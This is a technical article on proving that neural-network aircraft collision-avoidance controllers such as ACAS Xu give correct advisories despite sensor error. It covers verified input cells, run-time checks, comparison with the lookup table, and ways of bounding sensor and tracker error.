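# Sensor Error and Verified Regions: Deciding Whether a Learned Controller's True State Is Covered by Its Proof

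## Verified cells and the gap between estimate and true state

A learned controller is a program that chooses a machine's actions using a function fitted to data, usually a neural network, instead of rules written by an engineer. Nobody can confirm that such a function is right by reading it. But if the network has only a few numerical inputs, a software tool can prove that its output is acceptable everywhere in a small region of the input space, and a check running alongside the controller can test whether the current input lies in a proven region. Safety depends on the machine's actual physical situation, however, and the proof covers only the numbers the network receives, which come from sensors that are never exact.

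### The ACAS X networks

Much of the research on such proofs has used the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), a family of controllers that track nearby aircraft and advise the pilot on a manoeuvre when a collision threatens. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes collision avoidance as the final layer of protection, after flight planning and air traffic control, and most active in the last minute before an impending collision. The aircraft that carries the system is called the ownship, and the aircraft it must avoid is the intruder. The system is meant to prevent a near mid-air collision (NMAC), which *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) defines as separation below 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically. ACAS Xa, the version for large crewed aircraft, advises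 climbs and descents. ACAS Xu, for unmanned aircraft, also advises turns, and the most widely studied networks imitate this turn logic.

*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) defines the seven inputs to the turn logic as follows.

| Input | Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Range | ρ | distance from ownship to intruder |
| Bearing | θ | direction of the intruder, measured from the ownship's heading |
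| Relative heading | ψ | direction in which the intruder is flying, measured from the ownship's heading |
| Ownship speed | v_own | speed of the ownship |
| Intruder speed | v_int | speed of the intruder |
| Time to loss of vertical separation | τ | seconds until the two aircraft are too close in altitude |
| Previous advisory | a_prev | the system's own last output |

The controller has five possible outputs, called advisories. Clear of conflict means no avoiding turn is needed. Weak left and weak right call for a turn at 1.5 degrees per second, and strong left and strong right call for a turn at 3 degrees per second.

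In the original design, the advisories come from a lookup table. The designers model an encounter as a Markov decision process, in which the current state and the advisory determine the probabilities of the next states. They assign a large penalty to a collision and smaller penalties to issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory. Dynamic programming then works backwards from the moment of collision to compute the expected total penalty for issuing each advisory in each state on a grid. In flight, the system looks up the current state and issues the advisory with the lowest expected penalty.

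Julian and colleagues report that the table dynamic programming produces for the turn logic takes up hundreds of gigabytes. Dropping grid points where the values vary smoothly shrinks it by a factor of 180, but the remaining 600 million numbers still take up over 2 GB, and older avionics would need a table under about 120 MB. The reduced table is also too large for the latest variants of one current flight management computer, which have 512 MB of memory according to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026). Because certifying new aircraft computers is slow and expensive, Julian and colleagues trained a neural network to reproduce the table's values, which cut the storage by a factor of about 1,000.

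Most later studies examine networks that divide the work further. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) describes 45 of them, one for each combination of the five previous advisories and nine values of τ. The previous advisory and τ select the network, which takes the remaining five inputs. HorizontalCAS, a simplified open-source system by Julian and Kochenderfer, also fixes both speeds, leaving three inputs per network. Having so few inputs makes proof practical, because the input space can be divided into small boxes and each one examined. This is impossible for a camera image, which has thousands or millions of input values.

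How faithfully the networks copy the table is less settled than the compression figure suggests. Julian and colleagues used a training method that penalised changes in the best advisory, and reported that their network kept 90–94% of the table's turn advisories. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compared five of the 45 networks with the tables point by point, and found 92–99% agreement where the table gives clear of conflict but only 57–70% where it calls for a turn. Part of the disagreement may come from a change of table rather than a poor fit, because Boniol and colleagues' tables hold nearly 90 million states for each previous advisory, while the earlier table had 120 million in all. Even so, the errors cluster in the states where the aircraft has to manoeuvre, and a designer cannot identify those states from an average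 accuracy figure.

### What a verifier proves on a box

Testing cannot fully supply that information, because each test covers one input and a region holds infinitely many. A verifier reasons about all of them at once. Given a network, a range for each input and a property of the output, it either proves that the property holds for every input in the ranges or returns a counterexample, an input at which the property fails. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) did this for the 45 ACAS Xu networks. It proved, for instance, that the output is always "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far enough away, and never "clear of conflict" when the intruder is close and on a collision course.

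Proving what a network can output is hard because of the function at each node. A node takes a weighted sum of the values in the layer before it and passes on max(0, sum). Once we know which nodes have positive sums, the whole network reduces to linear arithmetic, which a standard algorithm called the simplex method handles well. But each of these networks has 300 such nodes, so a naive search could have to check 2^300 combinations. Katz and colleagues extended simplex to split into cases only where it must. The problem is still NP-complete, so no known method is fast in the worst case, and small boxes are much easier to verify than large ones. Some faster verifiers compute an outer estimate of what the network can output. If that estimate lies within the acceptable outputs, the proof is complete. Otherwise, a slower tool has to settle the question.

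A designer who wants a map of the trustworthy inputs, and not just a few general properties, divides the input space into cells. A cell *c* is a box, with a lower and an upper limit on each input:

*c* = [l₁, u₁] × [l₂, u₂] × … × [lₙ, uₙ].

Write *N*(*z*) for the advisory that the network gives at input *z*, and *A*(*c*) for the set of all advisories it gives anywhere in the cell. Let *P*(*c*) be the permitted advisories, those which the specification accepts for every true state in the cell. The cell is verified when

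*A*(*c*) ⊆ *P*(*c*),

in words, when every advisory that the network can give in the cell is a permitted one. The verified region is the union of all verified cells.

Julian and Kochenderfer computed *A*(*c*) for HorizontalCAS. They retrained the networks to take the intruder's position as a distance ahead and a distance to the side instead of range and bearing, and divided the space of these two distances and the relative heading into 74.1 million cells. For each cell, each of the 40 networks and each of the five advisories, they used a verifier to check whether the network gives that advisory anywhere in the cell. This took 14.8 billion queries and 227 hours of processor time.

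Christensen and colleagues compared each of their HorizontalCAS networks with the table at all 53,792 grid points. At run time they round the measured state to the nearest point, so their guarantee covers every grid point but relies on rounding for the states in between. A proof over a box covers every state within the box's limits, which is useful when the input is a sensor reading that can fall anywhere. Both methods verify only a single run of the network. Whether a sequence of correct advisories keeps two aircraft apart also depends on how the aircraft move.

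The run-time membership check is trivial by comparison. It tests whether the current input lies in a verified cell by comparing each coordinate with that cell's limits. If it does, the system uses the network's advisory; if not, it switches to a fallback controller or action. The hybrid controller in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* keeps the relevant pieces of the lookup table as its fallback. ACAS X updates its advisory about once a second, and the check runs with each update.

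### From sensor to network

Katz and colleagues describe the ACAS Xu networks as taking in sensor data, but this is only loosely true because several stages of processing lie between a sensor and the network. Katz and colleagues trace these stages in their review of the field.

The first is measurement. The ownship sends an interrogation signal to the intruder's transponder, and the delay before the reply gives the range. The reply also contains the intruder's altitude, rounded to fixed steps. The ownship has to estimate the bearing from small differences in the strength and phase of the received signal, which is difficult. Bearing errors are also correlated in time. A reading that is too far left is likely to be followed by another, so averaging a few readings helps less than it would if the errors were independent. Many aircraft also broadcast their satellite-derived position. For gliders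 and other aircraft without a transponder, the ownship may depend on radar or cameras.

The tracker then runs a Kalman filter for each source of data. The filter combines each new measurement with a prediction of the intruder's motion to maintain a track, a running estimate of position and velocity. The system works out which tracks belong to the same aircraft and selects the best source for each aircraft. A tracker smooths out some of the measurement error but can add its own, for example when the intruder begins a turn that the motion model did not predict. The result may be a point estimate, with one value per quantity, or a spread of possible states (ACAS X uses a set of weighted samples). The simple membership check above works on a point estimate.

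The last step converts the track into the inputs in the table above, which can change the form of an error. A bearing error of one degree shifts the apparent position of an intruder 4,600 ft away sideways by about 80 ft. An error in altitude or vertical speed causes an error in τ, which selects the network. HorizontalCAS rounds τ down to one of eight values, so if the true τ is 10.2 seconds but the estimate is 9.8, it uses the network for 5 seconds instead of the one for 10. Only the previous advisory is free of sensor error, because the system keeps its own record of it.

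All this uncertainty is about the present. Katz and colleagues call it state uncertainty and distinguish it from outcome uncertainty, which is about what the two aircraft will do next. The lookup table accounts for outcome uncertainty through the probabilities in the decision process, but it assumes that the state is known, as do many proofs about the networks. Bak and Tran list the absence of sensor noise among their assumptions and concede that a real system would have to handle such noise.

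To keep the two kinds of state apart, let *x* be the true state, the actual physical situation, and *x̂* the estimate, the values that go into the network in its place. The error is *e* = *x̂* − *x*. Suppose that someone has established a bound on it, in the form of an error set *E* that contains every error that can occur. Then the true state must lie in the possible-state set

*S*(*x̂*) = { *x̂* − *e* : *e* ∈ *E* },

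which holds every true state consistent with the current estimate. The membership check tests whether *x̂* lies in the verified region, and it can pass while parts of *S*(*x̂*) lie outside.

### An example with two cells

An example with invented numbers and permitted advisories shows how this happens. The relative heading, the speeds, τ and the previous advisory are fixed and free of error, so only the intruder's position matters, measured as a distance ahead of the ownship and a distance to the side. Two neighbouring cells share an edge at 4,500 ft ahead.

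| Cell | Ahead (ft) | To the side (ft) | Permitted advisories | Result of verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 4,000–4,500 | 1,000–1,500 | weak left, strong left | verified |
| D | 4,500–5,000 | 1,000–1,500 | strong left only | failed: the network gives weak left at some points |

The tracker gives the estimate (4450, 1250), with an error of at most 100 ft in each coordinate. The check passes because the estimate is within the limits of C. The network takes the same estimate as input and outputs weak left, which C permits.

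But the intruder may be anywhere from 4,350 to 4,550 ft ahead and from 1,150 to 1,350 ft to the side. This is the possible-state set, and the strip of it beyond 4,500 ft lies in D. The strip is a quarter of the set's area, but that doesn't mean the intruder has a one in four chance of being in it, because the error bound doesn't specify which errors are likely. If the intruder is at (4520, 1250), the estimate is 70 ft short, which is within the bound, and the ownship begins a weak left turn where only a strong left is acceptable.

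The sensors were within their stated accuracy, the proof for C is sound, and the check compared correctly. But the network chose its advisory based on the estimate, and the acceptable advisories depended on the true state, which was on the other side of a cell boundary.

A perfect copy of the lookup table would not remove the problem either. Boniol and colleagues compress the ACAS Xu tables into binary decision diagrams, which reproduce the table's advisory exactly at every grid state and so avoid the network's approximation errors. But their system still looks up the grid state nearest to the estimate, so it could also return weak left when the estimate is in C and the intruder is in D.

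## Choosing what the check must guarantee

In the example with cells C and D, an exact copy of the lookup table could also have given a weak left turn. Whether that counts as a failure depends on what a passed check should guarantee. It might support any of three claims:

- Table equivalence: the advisory is right for the estimate, which usually means that the lookup table gives the same advisory for the same numbers.
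- True-state correctness: the advisory is permitted for the actual physical situation.
- Encounter safety: the two aircraft stay outside the NMAC limits until the encounter is over.

The table's advisory at input *z* is *T*(*z*). Table equivalence requires *N*(*x̂*) = *T*(*x̂*). Sensor error cannot affect this requirement because both sides use the same estimate *x̂*, and the true state *x* does not appear. True-state correctness compares an output computed from *x̂* with a requirement that depends on *x*, so it needs a bound on the difference between *x̂* and *x*. Encounter safety also depends on how the pilot responds and what the intruder does over the next minute.

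Giving a correct advisory for the true state at one moment is neither sufficient nor always necessary for a safe encounter. A series of permitted advisories can still end in a collision if the specification judges each one in isolation. Advising a weak turn where the specification permits only a strong one may do no harm if the system strengthens the turn a second later.

### Which claims published work makes

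The hybrid controller in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* and the German Aerospace Center's Safety Nets, which Christensen and colleagues describe, both aim for table equivalence. Each pairs a network with stored table entries for the inputs where the network goes wrong. The Safety Nets must match the table at every grid point. The hybrid controller works with boxes, and the table may give different advisories at different corners of a box. Its condition is therefore looser, requiring only that every advisory the network gives in a box is one the table also gives there.

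That condition cannot serve as a specification for the true state. Suppose the table gives weak left in one half of a box and strong left in the other. The hybrid controller's condition lets the network give either advisory anywhere in the box. But the permitted advisories *P*(*c*) must be acceptable for every true state in the cell, so if only the table's own choice is acceptable, this box has no permitted advisory. A usable specification must accept more than one advisory near the table's decision boundaries, so it must come from something other than the table's first choice.

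The guarantee can come from the geometry of the encounter. In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) worked out when each climb or descent advisory of ACAS Xa is safe. For an instruction to climb at 1,500 ft/min, they traced the path of a pilot who only just complies, accelerating at a quarter of *g* until the aircraft reaches that rate and then climbing steadily. The advisory is safe if the intruder stays outside the limits for a near mid-air collision (NMAC) along this path and every steeper one. They used a theorem prover to show that an aircraft following only safe advisories avoids an NMAC, provided that neither aircraft turns and the intruder keeps a constant velocity.

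This definition is strict because it assumes that the pilot follows the same advisory indefinitely. Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2019) used a more lenient one in *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions*. They called an advisory "safeable" if, after the pilot has followed it for one second, the system can still avoid a collision by issuing its strongest strengthening or reversal. To check networks for VerticalCAS, a simplified relative of ACAS Xa, they grouped the ownship's climb rates into bands 2 ft/s wide and assumed the worst rate in each band. Assuming the worst case turns a rule about single states into *P*(*c*) for a whole cell. In 42,032 queries, the verifier found 3,957 inputs where a network gave an unsafeable advisory although a safeable one existed. Most of these unsafeable advisories were "clear of conflict".

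True-state correctness needs these permitted sets, but neither study applied them to noisy estimates. Jeannin and colleagues explicitly assume that the ownship estimates the geometry perfectly, and Julian and colleagues evaluated the network at the same state they used to judge its advisory.

Other researchers aim directly at encounter safety. Bak and Tran argue that most verification of the ACAS Xu networks misses the system's main purpose, avoiding collisions, because it examines single outputs and ignores how the aircraft move. Julian and Kochenderfer include this motion, but their main proofs assume exact sensing. When they allowed for position errors of up to 5% of the range, they could no longer prove safety.

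### A formal statement for the true state

True-state correctness can be stated as a property to prove before flight or as a condition to test during it. The version for proof before flight uses the sum of two sets, which contains every result of adding a member of one to a member of the other:

*c* ⊕ *E* = { *x* + *e* : *x* ∈ *c*, *e* ∈ *E* }.

This is the enlarged cell, and it holds every estimate that a true state in *c* could produce. The advisory must be acceptable for *c* whichever of these estimates the network receives:

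*N*(*z*) ∈ *P*(*c*) for every *z* ∈ *c* ⊕ *E*.

We call this the enlarged-cell condition. Unless the sensors are always wrong, *E* contains zero and the enlarged cell includes all of *c*, so a cell that meets the condition is also verified in the ordinary sense. The reverse doesn't hold, because ordinary verification doesn't cover the estimates just outside the cell.

In flight, the system has one estimate and does not know which cell the true state is in. It can, however, list every cell that shares at least one point with the possible-state set *S*(*x̂*). Call these the touched cells. The run-time condition is

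*N*(*x̂*) ∈ *P*(*c*) for every cell *c* with *c* ∩ *S*(*x̂*) ≠ ∅.

If this condition holds, the advisory is permitted for the true state *x*, provided the error is within its bound and the cells cover all of *S*(*x̂*). The error bound ensures that *x* lies in *S*(*x̂*), so *x* lies in some touched cell *c*. By the condition, *N*(*x̂*) is in *P*(*c*), which contains only advisories that are acceptable for every true state in *c*, including *x*.

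The enlarged-cell condition implies the run-time condition if it holds for all the touched cells:

1. Take any touched cell *c* and a point *y* that lies in both *c* and *S*(*x̂*).
2. Since *y* is in *S*(*x̂*), there is an error *e* in *E* with *y* = *x̂* − *e*.
3. Then *x̂* = *y* + *e*, which is a point of *c* ⊕ *E*.
4. The enlarged-cell condition for *c* therefore gives *N*(*x̂*) ∈ *P*(*c*).

The same reasoning applies to each touched cell, which proves the run-time condition.

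Every cell that could contain the true state must meet the enlarged-cell condition, not only the cell that contains the estimate. The condition on C covers only true states in C, so a true state in D is covered only if D also meets the condition.

### The two conditions applied to C and D

With errors of up to 100 ft in each coordinate, C ⊕ *E* runs from 3,900 to 4,600 ft ahead and D ⊕ *E* from 4,400 to 5,100 ft, both between 900 and 1,600 ft to the side. They overlap from 4,400 to 4,600 ft ahead. An estimate in this band can come from either cell, so the network must give strong left throughout it. The strong turn is therefore required from an estimate of 4,400 ft, rather than from 4,500 ft as with exact sensing, so some intruders in C will trigger a stronger turn than necessary.

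The network in the example gives weak left at (4450, 1250), inside the band, so D fails the enlarged-cell condition. D would fail anyway, since the network gives weak left at some points of D itself. The run-time condition gives a separate answer for each estimate. In the table below, every estimate is 1,250 ft to the side, and we assume the network gives strong left at 4,700 ft.

| Estimate, ft ahead | Touched cells | Permitted in all of them | Network's advisory | Run-time condition |
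|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,300 | C | weak left, strong left | either of these, since C is verified | holds |
| 4,450 | C and D | strong left | weak left | fails |
| 4,700 | D | strong left | strong left | holds |

The estimate at 4,700 ft passes although D is not a verified cell. The run-time condition concerns only the advisory the network has just given, so it needs no proof about the network. It does need a sound error set and a correct list of permitted advisories for each cell. A proof before flight shows which estimates are certain to meet the condition, and therefore where the aircraft will never need its fallback. A controller that often fails the run-time condition may be safe if its fallback is, but much of the benefit of using the network is lost.

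Sometimes no advisory can pass the check. If one touched cell permits only strong left and another permits only strong right, every advisory is wrong for at least one possible state, so retraining the network cannot help. The designer needs better sensors, smaller cells or a more lenient specification.

The specification also has to cover hopeless states, where every advisory leads to a collision. Jeannin and colleagues do not count these states as errors of the table, and Julian and colleagues leave them out of their search. In the notation here, both treatments amount to permitting every advisory in a hopeless state. This is sensible when the possible-state set contains both hopeless states and ones where the aircraft can still escape, because if no advisory were permitted in the hopeless states, the check would fail even when the network had chosen the advisory that works in all the others.

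### When the output is the same for every possible state

Another way to establish true-state correctness does not require the system to store permitted advisories. Suppose that the network gives the same advisory at every point of *S*(*x̂*), that *S*(*x̂*) includes the estimate itself, and that the true state is in a verified cell. The network was evaluated at *x̂*, but it would have given the same advisory at *x*. Since *x* is in a verified cell, the advisory it would have given there is permitted. In symbols,

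*N*(*x̂*) = *N*(*x*) ∈ *A*(*c*) ⊆ *P*(*c*), where *c* is the verified cell that contains *x*.

The sensor error then does not change the decision. This is most likely far from the decision boundaries. For example, the Reluplex proof shows that the networks always give "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far enough away, so the output is constant over a large region.

It is easy to overlook the assumption that the true state is in a verified cell. A constant output doesn't guarantee this. If the whole possible-state set lies in D and the network gives weak left throughout, the output is constant but wrong for every possible state. An estimate in a verified cell doesn't guarantee it either, because the true state may be in the next cell. The system can be sure only if every cell that the possible-state set touches is verified. In the example, the possible-state set for the estimate at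 4,450 ft touches D, which failed verification, so the argument does not apply there, whatever the network's output.

If every touched cell is verified and the output is constant, the run-time condition always holds, because each touched cell contains a possible state at which the network gives this advisory, so the advisory is permitted in that cell. The condition can also hold when the output varies. If two neighbouring cells both permit weak left and strong left, the network may switch between these advisories inside the possible-state set without harm, but a test for constant output would reject that estimate. Such a test would also need a verifier to examine the network over a whole set of inputs, either once a second in flight or in advance, whereas the run-time condition needs only the single output the network has already computed. The constant-output argument is therefore mainly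 useful for a system that records which cells passed verification but not which advisories each cell permits.

### The case for table equivalence

A designer could reasonably decide that no bound on sensor error is needed if *N*(*z*) = *T*(*z*) for every input *z*. In that case, *N*(*x* + *e*) = *T*(*x* + *e*) for every true state *x* and every error *e*, however large. The pilot receives the same advisory from the network as from the table, so the aircraft moves in the same way and the next measurement is the same, and this continues through the whole encounter. The network therefore can't be less safe than the table under any sensor, pilot or intruder, and every simulation and flight test of the table is also evidence about the network.

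Stroeve (2025), in *Stochastic dynamic agent-based modelling for evaluation of ACAS and DAA systems*, also describes how the table was validated on large sets of simulated encounters. Over several cycles, the designers changed the system, measured collision risk and unnecessary alerts, and adjusted the penalties behind the table. This work also accounted for sensor noise. The tracker gives the decision logic a probabilistic estimate instead of a single state, and validators added altimeter errors to their simulation results. A specification built from worst cases discards this balance between risks because it treats a very unlikely error like a common one. It may require a strong turn, or reject every advisory, where the table's advisory is a sensible compromise.

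Table equivalence also suits certification. Christensen and colleagues treat the table as the formal specification, which they can check exhaustively. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks developers to bound how far a network's performance may fall short on inputs outside its training data. Statistical bounds of this kind are usually too loose for large networks, but here the check covers every grid point, and the error after correction is zero. Even a poor network meets the requirement, though it needs more corrections.

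Finally, sensor error may not be the best place to spend effort. In *What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, Stroeve (2023) found that pilot performance contributes most to the risk that remains with a collision avoidance system, followed by the type of encounter and then sensor errors.

This is a strong argument for replacing an accepted table with an equivalent network. It shows that the replacement adds no risk, but not how much risk the table already carried.

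### What table equivalence leaves unproved

The validation with sensor noise was more limited than one would expect from the argument. According to Stroeve, most studies simulated each encounter without errors and then added a random altimeter error to the final vertical separation. This assumes the error does not affect the advisories. But an altitude error can make the system tell the pilot to descend instead of climb, which puts the aircraft on a completely different path.

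In one simulated encounter with ACAS Xa, only one of the two pilots follows the advisories. Without sensor errors, the system first advises this pilot to maintain the descent, then reverses to a climb after 5 seconds, and the aircraft pass 1,376 ft apart vertically. In one run with sensor errors, it advises the pilot to descend faster, and the aircraft have a near mid-air collision (NMAC). The combined altimeter error of the two aircraft has a standard deviation of only 76 ft.

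Stroeve compared the usual method with simulations that included the altimeter errors throughout. For ACAS Xa, including them throughout raised the estimated probability of an NMAC by 63% in encounters with horizontal turns, 20% in those with vertical rate changes, and 10% in those with both. In straight-line encounters, both methods gave estimates of about zero. For TCAS II, the rule-based system that airliners carry today, the increases were between 5.6% and 8.0%. Stroeve suggests that designers may have tuned ACAS Xa to the simplified treatment of errors, which made it less robust to real ones.

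These percentages do not measure the risk of an actual flight, because they are relative to each system's own estimate and the encounters were chosen to bring the aircraft within NMAC range. They also concern vertical advisories, not the turn advisories that the ACAS Xu networks imitate. But they undermine the assumption that earlier tests had fully covered noise. An equivalent network would inherit any weakness those tests missed.

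The table can also be wrong when the estimate is exact. Jeannin and colleagues compared an ACAS Xa table with their safe regions at 648.6 billion grid points. They assumed that the pilot takes three seconds to respond, and found that at 2.3% of the points the table's advisory was not safe by their definition although a safe one existed. Many of these cases may be harmless, because the definition doesn't account for later corrections and the real system would often change its advisory in time. But some revealed a real fault. In one, the advisory for a climbing pilot is to level off, which puts the aircraft on course for an NMAC about 20 seconds later. The developers traced this largely to an inaccurate estimate of the time until the aircraft would meet, and began improving it. A network that matched this table perfectly would have reproduced the fault and passed the check.

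Researchers have also demonstrated a narrower equivalence than the argument requires. The Safety Nets match the table only at grid points, while the original ACAS X design interpolates the penalties between those points. Jeannin and colleagues show that interpolation can make an advisory the best choice in the middle of a cell even when it isn't the best at any corner, so rounding to the nearest grid point would never select it there.

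Matching the best advisory is not enough either if the system receives a probabilistic estimate. Suppose the tracker considers two states equally likely. In one, the expected penalties are 10 for weak left and 12 for strong left; in the other, they are 100 and 20. The averages are 55 for weak left and 16 for strong left, so strong left is better. A network that reproduces only the best advisory gives weak left for one state and strong left for the other, without showing how large the penalty for a wrong choice would be. Christensen and colleagues trained their final networks to reproduce only the best advisory because such networks disagreed with the table at fewer grid points, which left fewer corrections to store. Julian and Kochenderfer kept the penalty values, which ACAS X also needs to choose an advisory when there are several intruders.

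The Safety Nets copy the tables of the simplified systems HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS, not the standardised table. Christensen and colleagues estimate that the full ACAS Xu would need about 1.2 billion states for each network, compared with 53,792 in HorizontalCAS. The validation record of the standardised table therefore does not apply to these networks, even if they match their own tables exactly.

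## Bounding the error of sensors and trackers

Both the enlarged-cell condition and the run-time condition depend on the error set *E*, which the example with cells C and D assumed to be 100 ft in each coordinate. A real system has to derive *E* from its sensors and tracker. The bound may be a worst case, which the error never exceeds, or a statistical limit, which it exceeds with a stated probability. A statistical bound supports a weaker conclusion. If the error falls outside *E* at 5% of checks, up to 5% of checks may pass an advisory that is wrong for the true state.

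### Worst-case bounds

Set-membership estimation keeps every state consistent with the measurements so far, given limits on the sensor error and the intruder's motion. Each update predicts where the intruder could have moved and discards the positions that the new measurement rules out. Fred Schweppe developed the idea in the late 1960s, and Dimitri Bertsekas and Ian Rhodes extended it soon afterwards.

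Suppose the intruder is 4,900 to 5,100 ft ahead and closing at 180 to 220 ft/s. The closing speed can change by at most 10 ft/s each second, which can alter the distance closed in the first second by up to 5 ft. One update then works as follows.

1. Predict. After one second the intruder is at least 4,900 − 220 − 5 = 4,675 ft ahead and at most 5,100 − 180 + 5 = 4,925 ft.
2. Measure. A sensor with an error of at most 100 ft reads 4,880 ft, so the intruder is between 4,780 and 4,980 ft ahead.
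3. Intersect. Only distances from 4,780 to 4,925 ft satisfy both limits.

The resulting interval is 145 ft wide, compared with 250 ft for the prediction alone and 200 ft for the measurement alone. If the tracker reports the midpoint, its error is at most 72.5 ft. A check in flight can use this interval as the possible-state set, but a proof before flight needs a fixed *E* that is large enough for every interval the tracker could produce.

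When the set covers several quantities, the designer must choose its shape. A box is simplest, but it cannot represent links between quantities. In the example, the intruder can be 4,925 ft ahead only if it has been closing at the slowest speed allowed, but a box also allows that distance with the fastest speed. Schweppe used ellipsoids, which can be tilted to fit such a link. Many newer methods use zonotopes, shapes made by adding line segments together. These can also be tilted, and a zonotope stays a zonotope when the motion model is linear. Its intersection with a measurement is usually not a zonotope, so the method replaces the intersection with a slightly larger zonotope that contains it.

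Worst-case sets need not be much larger than statistical ones. *Data-Driven Set-Based Estimation using Matrix Zonotopes with Set Containment Guarantees* (2021) reports sets about as large as the three-standard-deviation bounds from a Kalman filter with a fitted motion model. The method requires bounds on the noise but not its probability distribution. A variant with extra constraints on the zonotopes gave smaller sets but took more computation.

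The guarantee fails if a limit is wrong, and the calculation may not reveal this. Suppose the sensor in the example makes an error far above 100 ft and reads 4,580 ft. The measurement then allows 4,480 to 4,680 ft, which overlaps the prediction only between 4,675 and 4,680 ft. This interval is only 5 ft wide, so the estimate looks far more precise than it did with a good reading.

### Statistical bounds

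For many sensors, no hard limit on the error is available. In *Collision Avoidance for Unmanned Aircraft using Markov Decision Processes*, Temizer, Kochenderfer and colleagues simulated three kinds of sensor with the following standard deviations.

| Sensor | Range | Bearing | Other measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transponder interrogation | 50 ft | 10° | altitude in steps of 25 ft, plus a bias that stays constant during an encounter |
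| Radar | 50 ft | 10° in the text, 1° in the parameter list | elevation 1°, rate of change of range 10 ft/s |
| Camera or infrared | not measured | 0.5° | elevation 0.5°, rotation of the line of sight 0.5°/s |

Every error in the table except altitude error is modeled as Gaussian. A Gaussian distribution has no maximum, so a designer who wants a worst-case limit has to cut it off somewhere. Cutting it off at three standard deviations puts the transponder's bearing limit at 30 degrees, but the error still exceeds that limit about once in 370 readings, or about once every six minutes at one reading a second.

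A Kalman filter uses the standard deviations directly and takes a weighted average of the prediction and the measurement, whereas set-membership estimation intersects them. The weights depend on the squares of the standard deviations. If the prediction has a standard deviation of 80 ft and the measurement has one of 50 ft, the measurement gets 6,400/(6,400 + 2,500), or 72%, of the weight, and the new estimate has a standard deviation of 42 ft.

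For several quantities, the filter computes a covariance matrix *P*. Its diagonal holds the square of each standard deviation σᵢ, and the other entries record how the errors vary together. If the errors are Gaussian, the true state lies with a chosen probability in the ellipsoid

(*x* − *x̂*)ᵀ *P*⁻¹ (*x* − *x̂*) ≤ *k*.

The value of *k* comes from the chi-squared distribution. For a probability of 95%, it is 3.84 for one quantity, 5.99 for two and 11.07 for five. The smallest box around the ellipsoid extends √*k* standard deviations either side of the estimate in each coordinate. For the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network, that is 3.33 standard deviations at 95%.

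It is tempting to use two standard deviations for each input, because this covers about 95% of the errors in one quantity. But the true state is in the box only if all five errors are within their limits. If the errors are independent, the probability of this is

0.9545⁵ ≈ 0.79,

so the box misses the true state about once in five checks. The errors in range and bearing are not really independent, because both come from the same position estimate. Whatever the dependence, the joint probability lies between 77%, when no two inputs are ever outside their limits together, and 95%, when all five always fail together. A limit of 2.58 standard deviations on each input solves the problem. Each input then fails 1% of the time, and five such failures can add up to at most 5%, however the errors are related.

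These figures also depend on the shape of the distribution. Temizer and colleagues gave the altimeter bias a Laplace distribution with a scale of 40 ft. Its standard deviation is 57 ft, but it makes large errors more likely than a Gaussian with the same standard deviation does. The difference is small at 95%, where the limit is 120 ft for the Laplace distribution and 111 ft for the Gaussian. If the error may exceed its limit only once in ten million cases, the limits are 645 ft and 301 ft. No practical amount of flight data would contain enough of these rare errors to decide between the two distributions.

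Another weakness is that a standard Kalman filter computes its covariance entirely from the noise levels and motion model that the designer entered, not from the values the sensor returns. If a fault triples the bearing sensor's errors, the filter computes the same covariance as before.

### Integrity bounds for position reports

Aviation has its own way of bounding rare errors. Aircraft broadcast their satellite-derived positions through Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast (ADS-B), and each broadcast includes codes for the quality of the position. The US rule is the eCFR's *§ 91.227 Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast (ADS-B) Out equipment performance requirements*, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) explains the codes in its guidance for installers, *AC 20-165B* (2015).

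The accuracy code gives a radius that contains the position error at least 95% of the time when nothing is broken. The rule requires this radius to be less than 0.05 nautical miles, or 304 ft. The integrity code gives a larger radius, called the containment radius, which must be less than 0.2 nautical miles, or 1,215 ft. The probability that the error exceeds the containment radius without a warning must be at most one in ten million, per hour or per sample.

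The integrity requirement covers faulty satellite signals as well as ordinary error, so the containment radius is more than the accuracy radius extended to a smaller probability. A Gaussian error with a 95% radius of 304 ft would exceed 705 ft only once in ten million samples, but a faulty signal can cause errors that are practically impossible under the Gaussian model.

The containment radius comes from a protection level, which the satellite receiver recomputes in flight. The protection level is a radius that the position error will almost certainly not exceed undetected, given which satellites are in view and how accurate their signals should be. Many receivers compute it through receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM), which uses more satellites than a position fix requires and tests whether their signals agree. A protection level is close to what the run-time condition requires,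 because it bounds the current error instead of the average one.

Copying the broadcast radius into *E* would still be unwise. FAA guidance explains that protection levels from single-frequency RAIM are sound only down to about 0.1 nautical miles, or 608 ft. The calculation leaves out errors that become significant below that distance, such as signal reflections and atmospheric delays that affect several satellites alike. A receiver may output a smaller figure without achieving that level of protection.

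The one-in-ten-million figure also assumes that the avionics are working. A separate requirement allows one malfunction per 100,000 flight hours that makes an aircraft transmit a false position or quality code, a hundred times as many. It also matters whether a probability is per hour or per sample, because at one sample a second, a per-sample probability of one in ten million can add up to 3.6 in 10,000 over an hour.

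Under the guidance, the position source should flag an integrity fault within 8 seconds, and the rule gives the aircraft 12 seconds to broadcast a change in its containment radius. The system may therefore use an invalid radius for 12 seconds of the last minute before a collision.

The rule's limits are large compared with the NMAC distance of 500 ft, and they apply to each aircraft separately. The ownship's position also has an error, and if both positions are wrong by 1,215 ft in opposite directions, the relative position is wrong by 2,430 ft. Many reports will be far more accurate, and the accuracy codes go down to 3 metres, but a fixed *E* must hold for every compliant aircraft, including the least accurate.

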